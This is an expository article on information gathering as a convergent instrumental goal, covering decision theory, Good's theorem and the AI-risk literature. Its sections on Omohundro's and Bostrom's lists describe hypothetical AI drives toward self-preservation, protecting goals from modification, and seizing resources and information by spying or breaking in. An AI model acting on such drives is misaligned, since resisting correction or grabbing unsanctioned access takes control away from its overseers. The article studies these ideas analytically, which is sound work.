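# Gathering information as an instrumental goal

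## Plans, instrumental goals and the claim about information

Gathering information means taking a step in order to learn something that will help later. A doctor orders a blood test before choosing a drug, and a traveller looks up the timetable before setting out for the station, though neither needs to care about blood counts or timetables for their own sake. The claim that most good plans include such a step, whatever their aim, draws on two fields. Decision theory has long had a way of calculating what an observation is worth, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what agents with very different aims would have in common. Two of these researchers, Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), brought the claim close to its present form in *P₂B*. They wrote that most good plans include steps to make better plans, and their first example of such a step was getting new,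 relevant data.

### Goals and planners

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Suppose someone's final goal is to see her sister in Lisbon. Buying a plane ticket is then an instrumental goal, and she no longer has a reason to buy one if her sister comes to see her instead. *Instrumental convergence*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the plane ticket to argue that a system that chooses actions by where they lead needs no separate module for buying tickets. The wish for a ticket follows from the wish to travel and some knowledge of how people travel.

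A *planner* is a system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and takes the ones it predicts will have the best consequences. Kumar and Kokotajlo count carrying out the plan as part of planning. They also include systems that mostly follow rules of thumb, provided the rules lead to much the same actions as the full calculation would. For example, a shopper who goes to the same market stall every week out of habit, and reconsiders only when the stall is shut, is a planner.

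A planner needs a *world model* to predict anything. A cook's world model covers which cupboard has the flour and how long the oven takes to heat. If the flour is somewhere else, the plan fails however well the cook reasoned. An *information step* is a step that an agent takes to learn something that later steps will use. It improves the world model, which the agent can then use to plan again. Such steps can be very small. Kumar and Kokotajlo give the example of a person who walks through a building while reading a phone and glances up to see where the door handle is.

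### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

Planners rarely know what an action will lead to, so the standard theory weights outcomes by their probabilities. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a driver has to get to the other side of a harbour. The direct road crosses a lifting bridge. With the bridge down the trip takes 10 minutes, and with the bridge up for a ship it takes 40. The ring road takes 20 minutes either way. From experience the driver gives a probability of 0.3 to the bridge being up. If each minute on the road costs her one unit of utility, the two routes compare as follows:

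- Bridge: 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−40) = −19
- Ring road: −20

The bridge is better, but only just. Then, at the junction, she notices a queue of cars on the bridge road.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability she should assign to the bridge being up. She takes her old probability, multiplies it by the probability of a queue if the bridge is up, and divides by the probability of a queue overall:

P(up | queue) = P(queue | up) × P(up) / P(queue)

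If a queue forms 80% of the time when the bridge is up, and 20% of the time when it is down because of ordinary traffic, the overall probability of a queue is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Seeing a queue raises the probability that the bridge is up to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The bridge route now has an expected utility of about −29, so she should take the ring road. If she had seen no queue, the probability would have fallen to about 0.10, and she would have kept to the bridge.

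Her *belief state* at any moment is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world. The queue is *relevant information* because it could change which route is best. Relevance depends on the options as well as the evidence. If the ring road took 45 minutes, the bridge route would be quicker even with the bridge up, so nothing she could learn about the bridge would change her choice.

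In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the usual economic argument for expecting any agent to reason like this. Drawing on the expected utility theorem, he argued that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility and revised its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or else it is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources and gain nothing it values in return. His simplest case is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person can drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards.

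Real people and programs fall well short of this ideal. The ideal is useful for the claim about information mainly because it defines "a better plan" exactly, as one with higher expected utility.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Some instrumental goals, such as getting money, serve nearly all final goals, while others, such as getting a plane ticket to Lisbon, serve few. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) claims that several instrumental values "are convergent", meaning that an agent that attains them is more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, and the values are *convergent instrumental goals*. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls Bostrom's version a leading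 statement of the idea but challenges how others use it in arguments about AI systems seeking power.

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" has to cover very different goals. In the same paper Bostrom defends the *orthogonality thesis*, on which an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. His examples are an artificial mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, one that wants to calculate the decimals of pi, and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Convergence is interesting because, even if minds can differ that much in what they want, an observer who does not know an agent's final goal can still hope to predict some of the means it will choose.

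Bostrom's statement moves from what would be useful to what agents will probably do. That step requires the agent to see that the means is useful. Bostrom says that this becomes more likely, other things being equal, as intelligence rises, which is why he mostly discusses a hypothetical superintelligence. In the Arbital article's example, an AI program will not seek more computing power as a means unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to reach more of its goals when it runs on more resources. The requirement is probably easier to meet for information, but the driver at the junction must still realise that she could be wrong about the bridge and that she could learn something by looking down the road.

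### Where knowledge appears on the lists

Omohundro drew up his list before Bostrom. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, describes a set of "drives" in advanced AI systems, by which he means tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. (Bostrom thought the word unhelpful, since it suggests a felt urge. Most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, he pointed out, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.) In Omohundro's order, such systems will:

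- model their own operation and improve themselves
- clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions
- come close to rational economic behaviour
- protect their utility functions from modification, and their measurements of utility from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

The knowledge on this list is mostly self-knowledge, and the list has no separate heading for knowledge of the outside world. In the lecture, Omohundro explained why self-knowledge comes so early. When a system changes its own software, it changes everything it will do afterwards, so a small mistake that altered its goals would be very bad by its present standards. It therefore has reason to gather detailed information about itself before it changes anything.

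Omohundro mentions information gathering in a later version of his argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The paper sorts the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Under resource acquisition, he says that systems will want to obtain information by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. In his running example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games seeks money for chess books and tutors. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a different list of four, which includes creativity and comes from another of Omohundro's papers, on self-improving systems.

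Bostrom's list has five entries:

- *Self-preservation*: an agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal.
- *Goal-content integrity*: an agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to act on them in future.
- *Cognitive enhancement*: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- *Technological perfection*: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
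- *Resource acquisition*: matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom covers information under cognitive enhancement, where he says in a single sentence that agents will "tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". He wrote "many kinds" deliberately, and spends most of the subsection on exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge. Learning takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage, so an agent may prefer to know less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He is also less convinced than Omohundro by the argument from exploitation. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose from holding some incoherent beliefs.

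A footnote to his discussion of resources returns to knowledge, with the example of an agent whose modest final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Even after the work seemed finished, the agent could use extra resources to gather more information, checking repeatedly that there really were 32 and that they met the specification, for as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* gives the most explicit treatment. Its list of strategies that are "plausibly/probably convergent" has separate entries for modelling the world accurately and for gaining evidence that separates credible hypotheses. The entry on evidence includes performing experiments and increasing sensory bandwidth, so long as the bandwidth is focused on relevant and unknown parts of the environment. Both main entries include the condition illustrated by the driver's case,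 that evidence matters insofar as the rival hypotheses would call for different strategies. The page offers little argument, but it states this condition more carefully than either Omohundro or Bostrom did in the main text of their papers.

In these arguments, knowledge is a means to other goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the scientific curiosity that people associate with wisdom, but an agent without curiosity could still have excellent reasons to run experiments. The lists support a weaker claim than the one about plans. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that information is often useful, so capable agents will tend to want it, but neither says how many good plans include a step for getting it.

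### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who say that "information is always useful" may have any of the following in mind:

- (a) Information never hurts a decision.
- (b) Most good plans contain an information step.
- (c) The same holds of every *sub-plan*, meaning a plan for one part of a larger plan.
- (d) Agents with different final goals would therefore behave alike in this respect.

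Claim (a) is a mathematical result that the statistician I. J. Good proved under idealised conditions and Bostrom states in a footnote. The *value of information* is the expected utility of deciding after an observation minus that of deciding without it, and in the standard model this is never negative. The model covers *free information*, an observation that uses no resources and changes only what the agent believes. Because the result is about averages, a particular observation can still lead to a worse outcome. In the harbour example, there is a 14% chance that the driver sees a queue although the bridge is down, in which case she takes the ring road and loses ten minutes. She is still right to look, because looking gives the better result on average. Bostrom adds that real cases often break the model's assumptions, for instance when other agents can see what an agent knows.

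Claim (b) does not follow from (a), because a harmless observation may still do no good, or too little to be worth making, and a good plan then leaves it out. The driver with the 45-minute ring road, for example, has no reason to look at the bridge, even though looking cannot hurt her. Getting from (a) to (b) requires two premises about the world. The first is that agents usually begin their plans ignorant of something that bears on what they should do, and the second is that finding it out is usually worth the trouble. Both premises are plausible for projects of any size, but neither follows from the mathematics.

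Claim (c) is much stronger than (b). If a visitor asks for directions once, at the start, the whole plan contains an information step even if none of its later parts do. Read literally, (c) could also lead to a regress, since asking for directions is itself a sub-plan and would need its own information step.

Claim (b) does not imply (d), because two agents whose plans each contain an information step may need to learn quite different things, and in quite different ways. Bostrom makes a similar point about convergent goals in general, saying that we can predict that agents will pursue them but not which actions they will take. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives more reason to think actions are predictable. It argues that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies, and more so as agents become more competent, just as two very strong chess engines are more likely than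 two weak ones to solve a given problem in the same way. But the two engines share a goal, so the comparison shows that skill makes methods more alike without showing how much methods differ when goals do. At the harbour, the pilot of an incoming ship would watch the same bridge as the driver, hoping to see it up, while a passenger on the ring-road bus would have no reason to look at it.

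## The argument that making better plans is the common instrumental goal

Omohundro and Bostrom justify each convergent instrumental goal separately. In *P₂B*, written in October 2021, Kumar and Kokotajlo argue that every goal on the older lists is a special case of one maxim, "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal". The name is short for "Plan to P₂B Better", which contains itself because better plans usually include steps towards plans that are better still. If they are right, people look things up for the same reason that they save money and look after their health, which is to be better able to plan later.

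### From one planner to the next

Kumar and Kokotajlo describe instrumental goals as ways of passing the buck. A planner that cannot finish the job now hands it on to a planner that comes later. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. If a planner cannot reach its final goal by one obvious action or sequence of actions, it must leave the rest to a later planner, usually its own future self.
2. The planner can often do something now that puts the later planner in a better position, either closer to the goal or able to approach it faster.
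3. Some of these actions would help with almost any final goal.
4. To put a later planner with the same goal in a better position is to bring about more or better planning towards that goal.
5. So bringing about more or better planning is a convergent instrumental goal, and the familiar ones are instances of it.

A footnote to the post partly explains the metaphor "closer to the goal" by comparing it to edit distance, the number of letters one has to add, remove or change to turn one word into another. Kumar and Kokotajlo imagine a similar distance between the current world and one in which the agent has what it wants. The world changes all the time anyway, and the more capable planners there are with a given goal, the larger the share of changes that reduce this distance.

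Premise 1 is close to true by definition, and premise 4 is a definition. The argument depends mainly on the claims that a planner can often improve a later planner's position and that some improvements serve almost any goal. These are claims about the world and could be false in particular cases. For example, a defendant waiting for the jury to return may have nothing useful left to do. Kumar and Kokotajlo support the claims by pointing out that planning tends to fail in a few recognisable ways: the world model is inaccurate or unwieldy, there are too few actions to choose from, or the planner wastes time assessing them. A planner that notices such a fault can often fix it, which is why they call planning "self-correcting".

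### Better planners, better options, more planners

They list three ways of following the maxim:

- *Make the planners with your goal better at planning*, for instance by getting them new relevant data or faster algorithms, or by protecting their values from drifting.
- *Give those planners better options*, for instance by moving them to a better place or getting them money and power.
- *Make there be more of them*, by staying in existence with the same goal, hiring people, winning converts or building successors.

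An agent can usually affect itself more easily than it can affect any other planner, so the advice applies first to the agent itself. One commenter on the post doubted that more planners would often be useful, since the same hardware would probably do more good arranged differently. That depends on the task, since ten searchers will cover a forest faster than one who thinks ten times as fast.

The goals on the older lists fit fairly easily under these headings. Kumar and Kokotajlo count cognitive enhancement, creativity and the efficient use of resources as ways of improving the existing planner. Goal-content integrity maintains the number of planners with the goal, because an agent whose goal changes is no longer one of them. Kumar and Kokotajlo treat Omohundro's drive to protect measurements of utility from corruption in much the same way. Self-preservation and resource acquisition are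 better tests of the claim, because neither is obviously about planning.

Self-preservation fits the maxim well in most cases. If a planner leaves the rest of its task to its future self, that future self has to exist and want the same thing. The maxim also explains an exception. Suppose a courier with an urgent letter hands it to a faster courier who is just as keen to see it delivered. The first courier's survival then hardly matters to the delivery, because a better planner now has the goal. The maxim fits less well when an agent has to stay alive but has nothing left to plan. For example, a man who leans on a door to hold back floodwater until help comes serves his goal by staying where he is. Kumar and Kokotajlo can still apply the maxim to him because they count carrying out a plan as part of planning, but "planning" then includes physical acts such as leaning on a door.

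Resource acquisition counts as making better plans only in a looser sense. In the harbour example, the driver's best route had an expected utility of −19. If a friend gives her a pass for a car ferry that always takes 12 minutes, the expected utility of her best option rises to −12. An extra option can never lower the expected utility of the best one, provided that having it carries no downside and the planner compares the options correctly. The pass therefore gives her a better plan, in that its expected utility is higher, but she learns nothing about the bridge and reasons no better than before.

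Kumar and Kokotajlo also include ordinary steps in a plan towards the goal under "better options". Buying a ticket to Lisbon would then follow the maxim, because a traveller with a ticket has better options tomorrow, even though such a ticket is useful for few goals. The maxim therefore covers useful steps of every kind, and premise 3 is needed to identify the convergent ones.

Gathering new data counts as making better plans without stretching the term, since it directly improves the planner's world model. But an agent could pursue better plans for years by saving money and hiring staff instead. Anyone who claims that most good plans include an information step therefore needs another reason to expect agents to choose data so often.

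### Planning again with a new piece of data

Kokotajlo (2021) also claimed in *Agency*, a series of posts he began that December, that the most common way to follow the maxim is to plan to plan again almost immediately, with new relevant data. His example is again the person who glances up from a phone while walking to a door. The walker can't decide where to put his hand until he sees the doorknob, so his plan is to look up and then do whatever opens the door. He leaves the details until half a second later, when he will have a slightly better world model and can choose when and where to reach. A footnote to *P₂B* describes the example as an "aha" moment, because it showed that even everyday actions follow the maxim.

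Kokotajlo extends the claim to longer timescales. People make small plans inside larger ones, and he would bet that all realistic agents do the same. He thinks that medium and long-term plans usually involve getting new data too. How convincing this is depends on what counts as a step. People glance at things far more often in a day than they buy things or recruit helpers, so the claim is very likely true of people if every glance counts. Research on eye movements gives some idea of how many glances there are. However, counting steps does not show how much each one contributes, and Kokotajlo gives no count for projects that take months.

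Kokotajlo uses this small cycle to explain what agents are. Sensors take in data, a learning process uses the data to improve the world model, a planner uses the model to choose an action, and the action exposes the sensors to new data. He compares the cycle to fire, which uses heat, fuel and oxygen to produce more heat, which ignites more fuel. An agent starts with some data, money and power and, if its plans go well, ends up with more. These don't all have to increase in every cycle. For example, a company may spend heavily on market research one year and earn the money back the next.

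He also asks whether the loop needs a planner. He thinks a system that only imitated whoever had done well would gather knowledge and money much as a planner does, but would do worse where there was nobody good to imitate. He grants that the account does not capture everything people mean by "agent", and that he has analogies and intuitions for it but no proof or decisive study. The analogy with fire also breaks down for information, because any heat helps a fire but only relevant data helps a planner. An agent that collected facts at random could have a lot of data and still plan badly.

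An agent may also come to value the means for its own sake. Kumar and Kokotajlo note that planners often replace parts of the calculation with rules of thumb, so some end up pursuing money, or better planning itself, as a final goal. They credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the point that training may produce AI systems that want power, survival or learning for their own sake, because these are useful in so many environments. A system that valued learning in this way would keep gathering information even when it served no other goal.

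### Choosing what to learn from

In the comments on the post, Kokotajlo named his biggest influence as *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's safety proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to someone else. Gwern calls such systems tool AIs and argues that agent AIs, which act on their own, will outcompete them. One reason is economic, since waiting for people to approve every action slows a system down. The other is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to learn from.

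Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees above which a glue fails. Each test shows whether the glue holds at one temperature. Picking temperatures at random would take roughly a thousand tests, but always testing the middle of the remaining range would take ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Gwern cites a result of this form from the theory of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it will learn most from. On a simple problem, this reduces the number of examples needed to get the program's error down to ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

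Gwern argues that most examples teach a learner very little because it can already predict them. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat can learn more from a second cat photograph than from a hundredth dog photograph. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that were not in the records, and improved from professional level to better than any human.

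The essay also includes what Gwern calls a trivial proof. An agent can match any tool by only answering questions, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

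The argument gives good reason to think that a learner does better if it can pick its data. It gives less reason to think that the learner must be an agent in any fuller sense, since a program can choose which photograph to learn from next without pursuing anything in the outside world. A learner can also learn a lot from data that someone else chose. Gwern remarks on how well GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting a large body of existing text, could imitate agents.

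### Objections to the maxim

Kumar and Kokotajlo raise the most obvious objection themselves, which is that they define "planner" and "better" so broadly that the maxim is true by definition. They reply "Fair enough", and say that they offer it as a useful frame for questions about agency, alongside the more detailed lists. A commenter complained that they had not explained what the frame was for, so readers could not judge it. The answer was that later posts would use it to explain what agency is and why it is powerful. Several followed before Kokotajlo gave the series a lower priority because other people were publishing good work along similar lines.

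The objection succeeds against the reduction, because classifying self-preservation as a kind of better planning doesn't help anyone predict anything new about an agent. The objection doesn't work against Kumar and Kokotajlo's claim that a planner can often improve a later planner's position, or against Kokotajlo's later claim that new data is the most common way to do so. Both of these claims could turn out to be false, and the claim about information depends on them.

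Another commenter questioned whether planning comes first. Resources may help an agent make better plans, but one could as easily say that better planning helps it acquire resources, because it can then use resources that it could not use before. If someone objected that agents reach their goals by carrying out plans, the commenter would reply that they also reach them by using resources. The commenter thought this might be nitpicking and agreed that there was a single phenomenon, whatever people called it.

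This objection seems right too. A general with perfect information and no army achieves as little as one with an army and no idea where the enemy is. Planning and resources each make the other more valuable, and the argument doesn't show that planning is more basic. The case for information steps requires only that learning something is often among the best available ways to improve one's position.

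The most technical objection concerns lookup tables. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent might be in. In theory, someone could work out the best possible policy in advance and store it as a table, and a machine that read its actions off the table could never improve its planning. But the commenter who raised this objection said that agents that follow optimal policies tend to stay alive and seek power, as some theorems show under particular assumptions. If so, a machine can have the familiar instrumental goals even when it cannot improve its planning. Another commenter replied that, under the post's broad definition, anything that acts like a planner is one, so the table improves "its planning" whenever it picks an action that helps towards the goal its behaviour suggests.

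The reply saves the maxim but leaves it with less content, since a machine whose table never changes does not get better at planning in any ordinary sense. A table for the harbour example would have the entry "look down the bridge road" for a driver who has just reached the junction, "take the ring road" for one who has looked and seen a queue, and "take the bridge" for one who has looked and seen none. The table stays the same, but it still contains a step for gathering information, because what the driver does after looking depends on what she saw. A plan can therefore include gathering information without any improvement in the planner's reasoning, which makes the claim about information safer than the maxim in this respect.

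A further exchange was about agents that do not have a single goal. If a mind has two parts that want different things, the parts could do well to trade with each other, and the maxim, with its talk of "your goal", does not describe this naturally. The reply was that a system with no goals has no instrumental goals either, and that a trade which does advance the system's goal is simply a form of self-improvement. This is a fair defence, but it means that the argument applies to divided people and organisations only so far as one can say what they want. (A separate worry, that a planner might go on improving its plans for ever, is really about when to stop.)

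### What a general agent must know

According to Premise 3, some improvements help with almost any goal. One of these is a more accurate world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also show how to recover the model from the agent's choices alone.

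The setting has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of results to bring about in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of results in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of reaching the goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

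In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose the bridge is up on 30% of visits, independently each time, and an observer wants to learn this from the driver's behaviour. He gives her the goal of visiting the bridge 100 times and finding it up either at most k times or more than k times. Her first action commits her to one of these alternatives. She should choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If she always picks the likelier alternative, she will switch at k = 30, so the observer can infer the probability from where she switches, even if she has never explicitly estimated it.

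For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the theorem limits the error as follows:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have the probability right to within about 0.2 at depth 101. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. This fits the argument from passing the buck, which also applies only to agents that cannot finish the job at once.

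They tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result supports premise 3 in the case of world models. An agent with an accurate model can work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, and by the theorem, no agent can be good at enough different goals without such a model. But the theorem is about a single agent that can reach many goals, whereas premise 3 also covers agents that each have only one goal. For example, a driver who only ever wants to cross the harbour doesn't need to know the rest of the city.

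It gives much less support to the claim that plans contain information steps. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the model exists, and that the agent need not use it for planning. The agents in the experiment also learned from a record of random actions, so they acquired their models without choosing what to observe. And an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and already has a perfect model of it has no information left to gather.

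"World model" can also mean several things. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) complains that the concept is still loosely defined and covers anything from models that predict how an environment will change to models that generate observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues mean a model that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The walker with the phone probably has an excellent model of this kind and knows what happens when someone turns a doorknob, but he doesn't know the present state, namely where this doorknob is.

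*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, as the walker does. The extension also covers agents that choose partly at random, and it requires less generality, since the agent need only be good at goals with two alternatives. It still concerns what a capable agent must have learned about its environment, not whether the agent's plans include steps for learning more.

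In their discussion of the theorem, Richens and colleagues argue that in many real environments, nobody can feasibly learn an accurate enough model beforehand. An agent that has to manage long tasks in such an environment will need to learn partly as it acts, and it can do this only as fast as it can interact with the world.

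## What information is worth to a decision

An agent that has to learn while it acts can't observe everything, so it needs a way to decide which observations are worth making. One way is to calculate the value of information for each.

Suppose a visitor is trying to leave a building and must choose between two doors, only one of which leads to the exit. She thinks the exit is behind the left door with probability 0.6 and behind the right door with probability 0.4. Finding the exit has a utility of 10 for her, and choosing the wrong door has a utility of 0. Without more information, she should go left, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 4 for going right.

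Between the doors hangs a sign with an arrow, which points to the correct door 80% of the time, wherever the exit is. There are four possibilities:

- The exit is on the left and the arrow points left: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- The exit is on the left and the arrow points right: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- The exit is on the right and the arrow points left: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- The exit is on the right and the arrow points right: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

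The arrow points left with a probability of 0.56, and by Bayes' rule her probability that the exit is on the left should then rise to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. The arrow points right with a probability of 0.44, and her probability for the left door should then fall to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. In both cases she does best to follow the arrow, and she finds the exit with a probability of 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. Looking first therefore has an expected utility of 8, and the sign is worth 8 − 6 = 2. The answer of a guard who knows where the exit is would be worth 4, because it would make her certain of getting 10.

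To write this as a formula, let *a* stand for an action, *s* for a state of the world, *e* for an observation the agent might make, and U(a, s) for the utility of taking action *a* in state *s*. Then:

- Choosing blind: V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)
- Observing first: V₁ = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)
- Value of information: V₁ − V₀

The sign Σ means "add up over all cases", and maxₐ means "take the largest value that any action gives". In the first line, the agent picks a single action to use in all cases. In the second, it picks the best action for each observation it might make, and the formula averages the resulting values over the observations. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues credit Ronald Howard with first defining the value of information in a 1966 paper, though other writers had used the same quantity before him.

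Making an observation usually takes something the agent values, such as time or money. If this lowers the agent's utility by the same amount whatever happens, the observation's net value is the value of its information minus that amount. Suppose the visitor has to walk down the hall to read the sign, and the walk lowers her utility by 0.5. The sign then has a net value of 1.5. If the guard wants a tip worth 3, his answer has a net value of 1, so she should read the sign instead, even though the guard knows more.

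She shouldn't both read the sign and pay the guard. Once she has read the sign, she expects to get 8, so the guard's answer adds only 2 on average. Whichever way the arrow points, his answer adds less than the 3 he charges. So the value of two observations together is not always the sum of their separate values.

### Good's theorem

The claim that free information never hurts a decision is usually known as Good's theorem. I. J. Good proved it in a three-page note in 1967, in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle, which Ayer raised in criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. A horse named Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything one knows about the race. On the logical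 view both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that a coherent agent expects to do at least as well with more evidence, and often better.

Others had reached the result before Good. L. J. Savage proved a version of it in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Frank Ramsey proved one in the 1920s, in a manuscript published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). The logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) thinks that philosophers have sadly neglected it.

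The proof is easiest to follow if one splits the expected utility of each action according to what the agent would have observed. For the doors, this gives the following table:

| | Arrow points left | Arrow points right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Go right | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

The 1.2, for instance, is the 0.12 probability that the exit is on the left while the arrow points right, multiplied by 10. In general, the entry for action *a* and observation *e* is

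f(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s)

The proof then takes four steps:

1. An agent that chooses blind has to pick a single row. Each row total is the expected utility of that action, because in any given state the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1. So V₀ = maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e), the largest row total. For the visitor this is 6.
2. An agent that observes first can pick a different row in each column. By Bayes' rule P(e) P(s | e) = P(s) P(e | s), so V₁ = Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e), the sum of the largest entries in the columns. For the visitor this is 4.8 + 3.2 = 8.
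3. Take the row that is best for the blind agent. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry in that row. Adding up the columns gives V₁ ≥ V₀.
4. The two are equal exactly when the blind agent's row has the largest entry, or ties for it, in every column with a positive probability. In other words, information is worth nothing exactly when the action that the agent would have chosen anyway is still a best action after every observation it might make.

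Skyrms remarks in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two values differ only in the order of two operations. The uninformed agent adds up and then takes the maximum, while the informed agent does this in the reverse order.

Counting policies leads to the same result. A visitor who can't see the arrow can either always go left, with an expected utility of 6, or always go right, with an expected utility of 4. A visitor who can see it has two more policies, following the arrow, with an expected utility of 8, and doing the opposite, with an expected utility of 2. Adding policies can't lower the best expected utility available, so an agent that can always ignore what it sees can't expect to lose by looking.

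According to Torsell's history, Good raised an objection to his own argument. Ayer had asked why people should use all the evidence they already have, whereas the theorem is about collecting more. Good replied that existing evidence can be thought of as a record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. On this reading, the theorem also covers acts like rereading one's notes or trying to remember where one left the keys.

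### Evidence that makes no difference

Now suppose the visitor starts out surer of the left door and gives it a probability of 0.9. Choosing blind has an expected utility of 9. The sign is as reliable as before, but the table now looks like this:

| | Arrow points left | Arrow points right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Go right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Going left is best in both columns, so V₁ is 7.2 + 1.8 = 9 and the sign is worth nothing. It does give her information about the exit. If the arrow points right, her probability for the left door falls from 0.9 to about 0.69, but she still goes left. The guard's answer is still worth 10 − 9 = 1, because in one case out of ten it would send her through the other door.

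For two doors with these payoffs, if *p* is her probability for the likelier door and *q* is the reliability of the sign, the sign is worth 10 × (q − p) when *q* is greater than *p*, and nothing otherwise. At *p* = 0.8, an arrow pointing right would leave her undecided between the doors, and the sign would still be worth nothing. This agrees with Pettigrew's condition for a strict gain, which is that the agent thinks she might learn something that makes her original choice no longer optimal.

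Observations that are worthless individually can be valuable together. If the visitor with the prior of 0.9 could read two such signs whose errors were independent, she would go right when both arrows pointed right. The pair would be worth 0.28, but an agent that assessed each sign separately would read neither.

Ramsey drew the theorem as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the agent's probability for some proposition, and the curve shows the expected utility of the best action given that probability. For the visitor, the curve is a V that falls from 10 to 5 as her probability for the left door rises from 0 to 0.5, then climbs back to 10. An observation replaces her present probability with one of several later ones, whose average is the present one. At a prior of 0.6, the later probabilities are 0.86 and 0.27, on opposite arms of the V. A straight line between those two points is 2 units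 above the curve at 0.6, and this gap is the value of the sign. At a prior of 0.9, the later probabilities are 0.97 and 0.69. Both are on the right arm, so the line runs along the curve and the sign has no value.

Ramsey's own curve has no straight parts, because he assumed that the agent can adjust its action smoothly and that different probabilities call for different adjustments. He therefore concluded that the gain must be positive unless the evidence is irrelevant to the proposition. To apply his assumption to the doors, suppose the visitor doesn't choose a door but states a probability that the exit is on the left, and loses 10 times the square of her error (the truth counts as 1 if the exit is on the left and 0 if it isn't). With a prior of 0.9, she should state 0.9, and her expected loss is 0.9. Reading the sign lets her state 0.97 or 0.69 instead, which lowers the expected loss to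 about 0.75. The sign is therefore worth about 0.15 for this task, although it was worth nothing for choosing a door.

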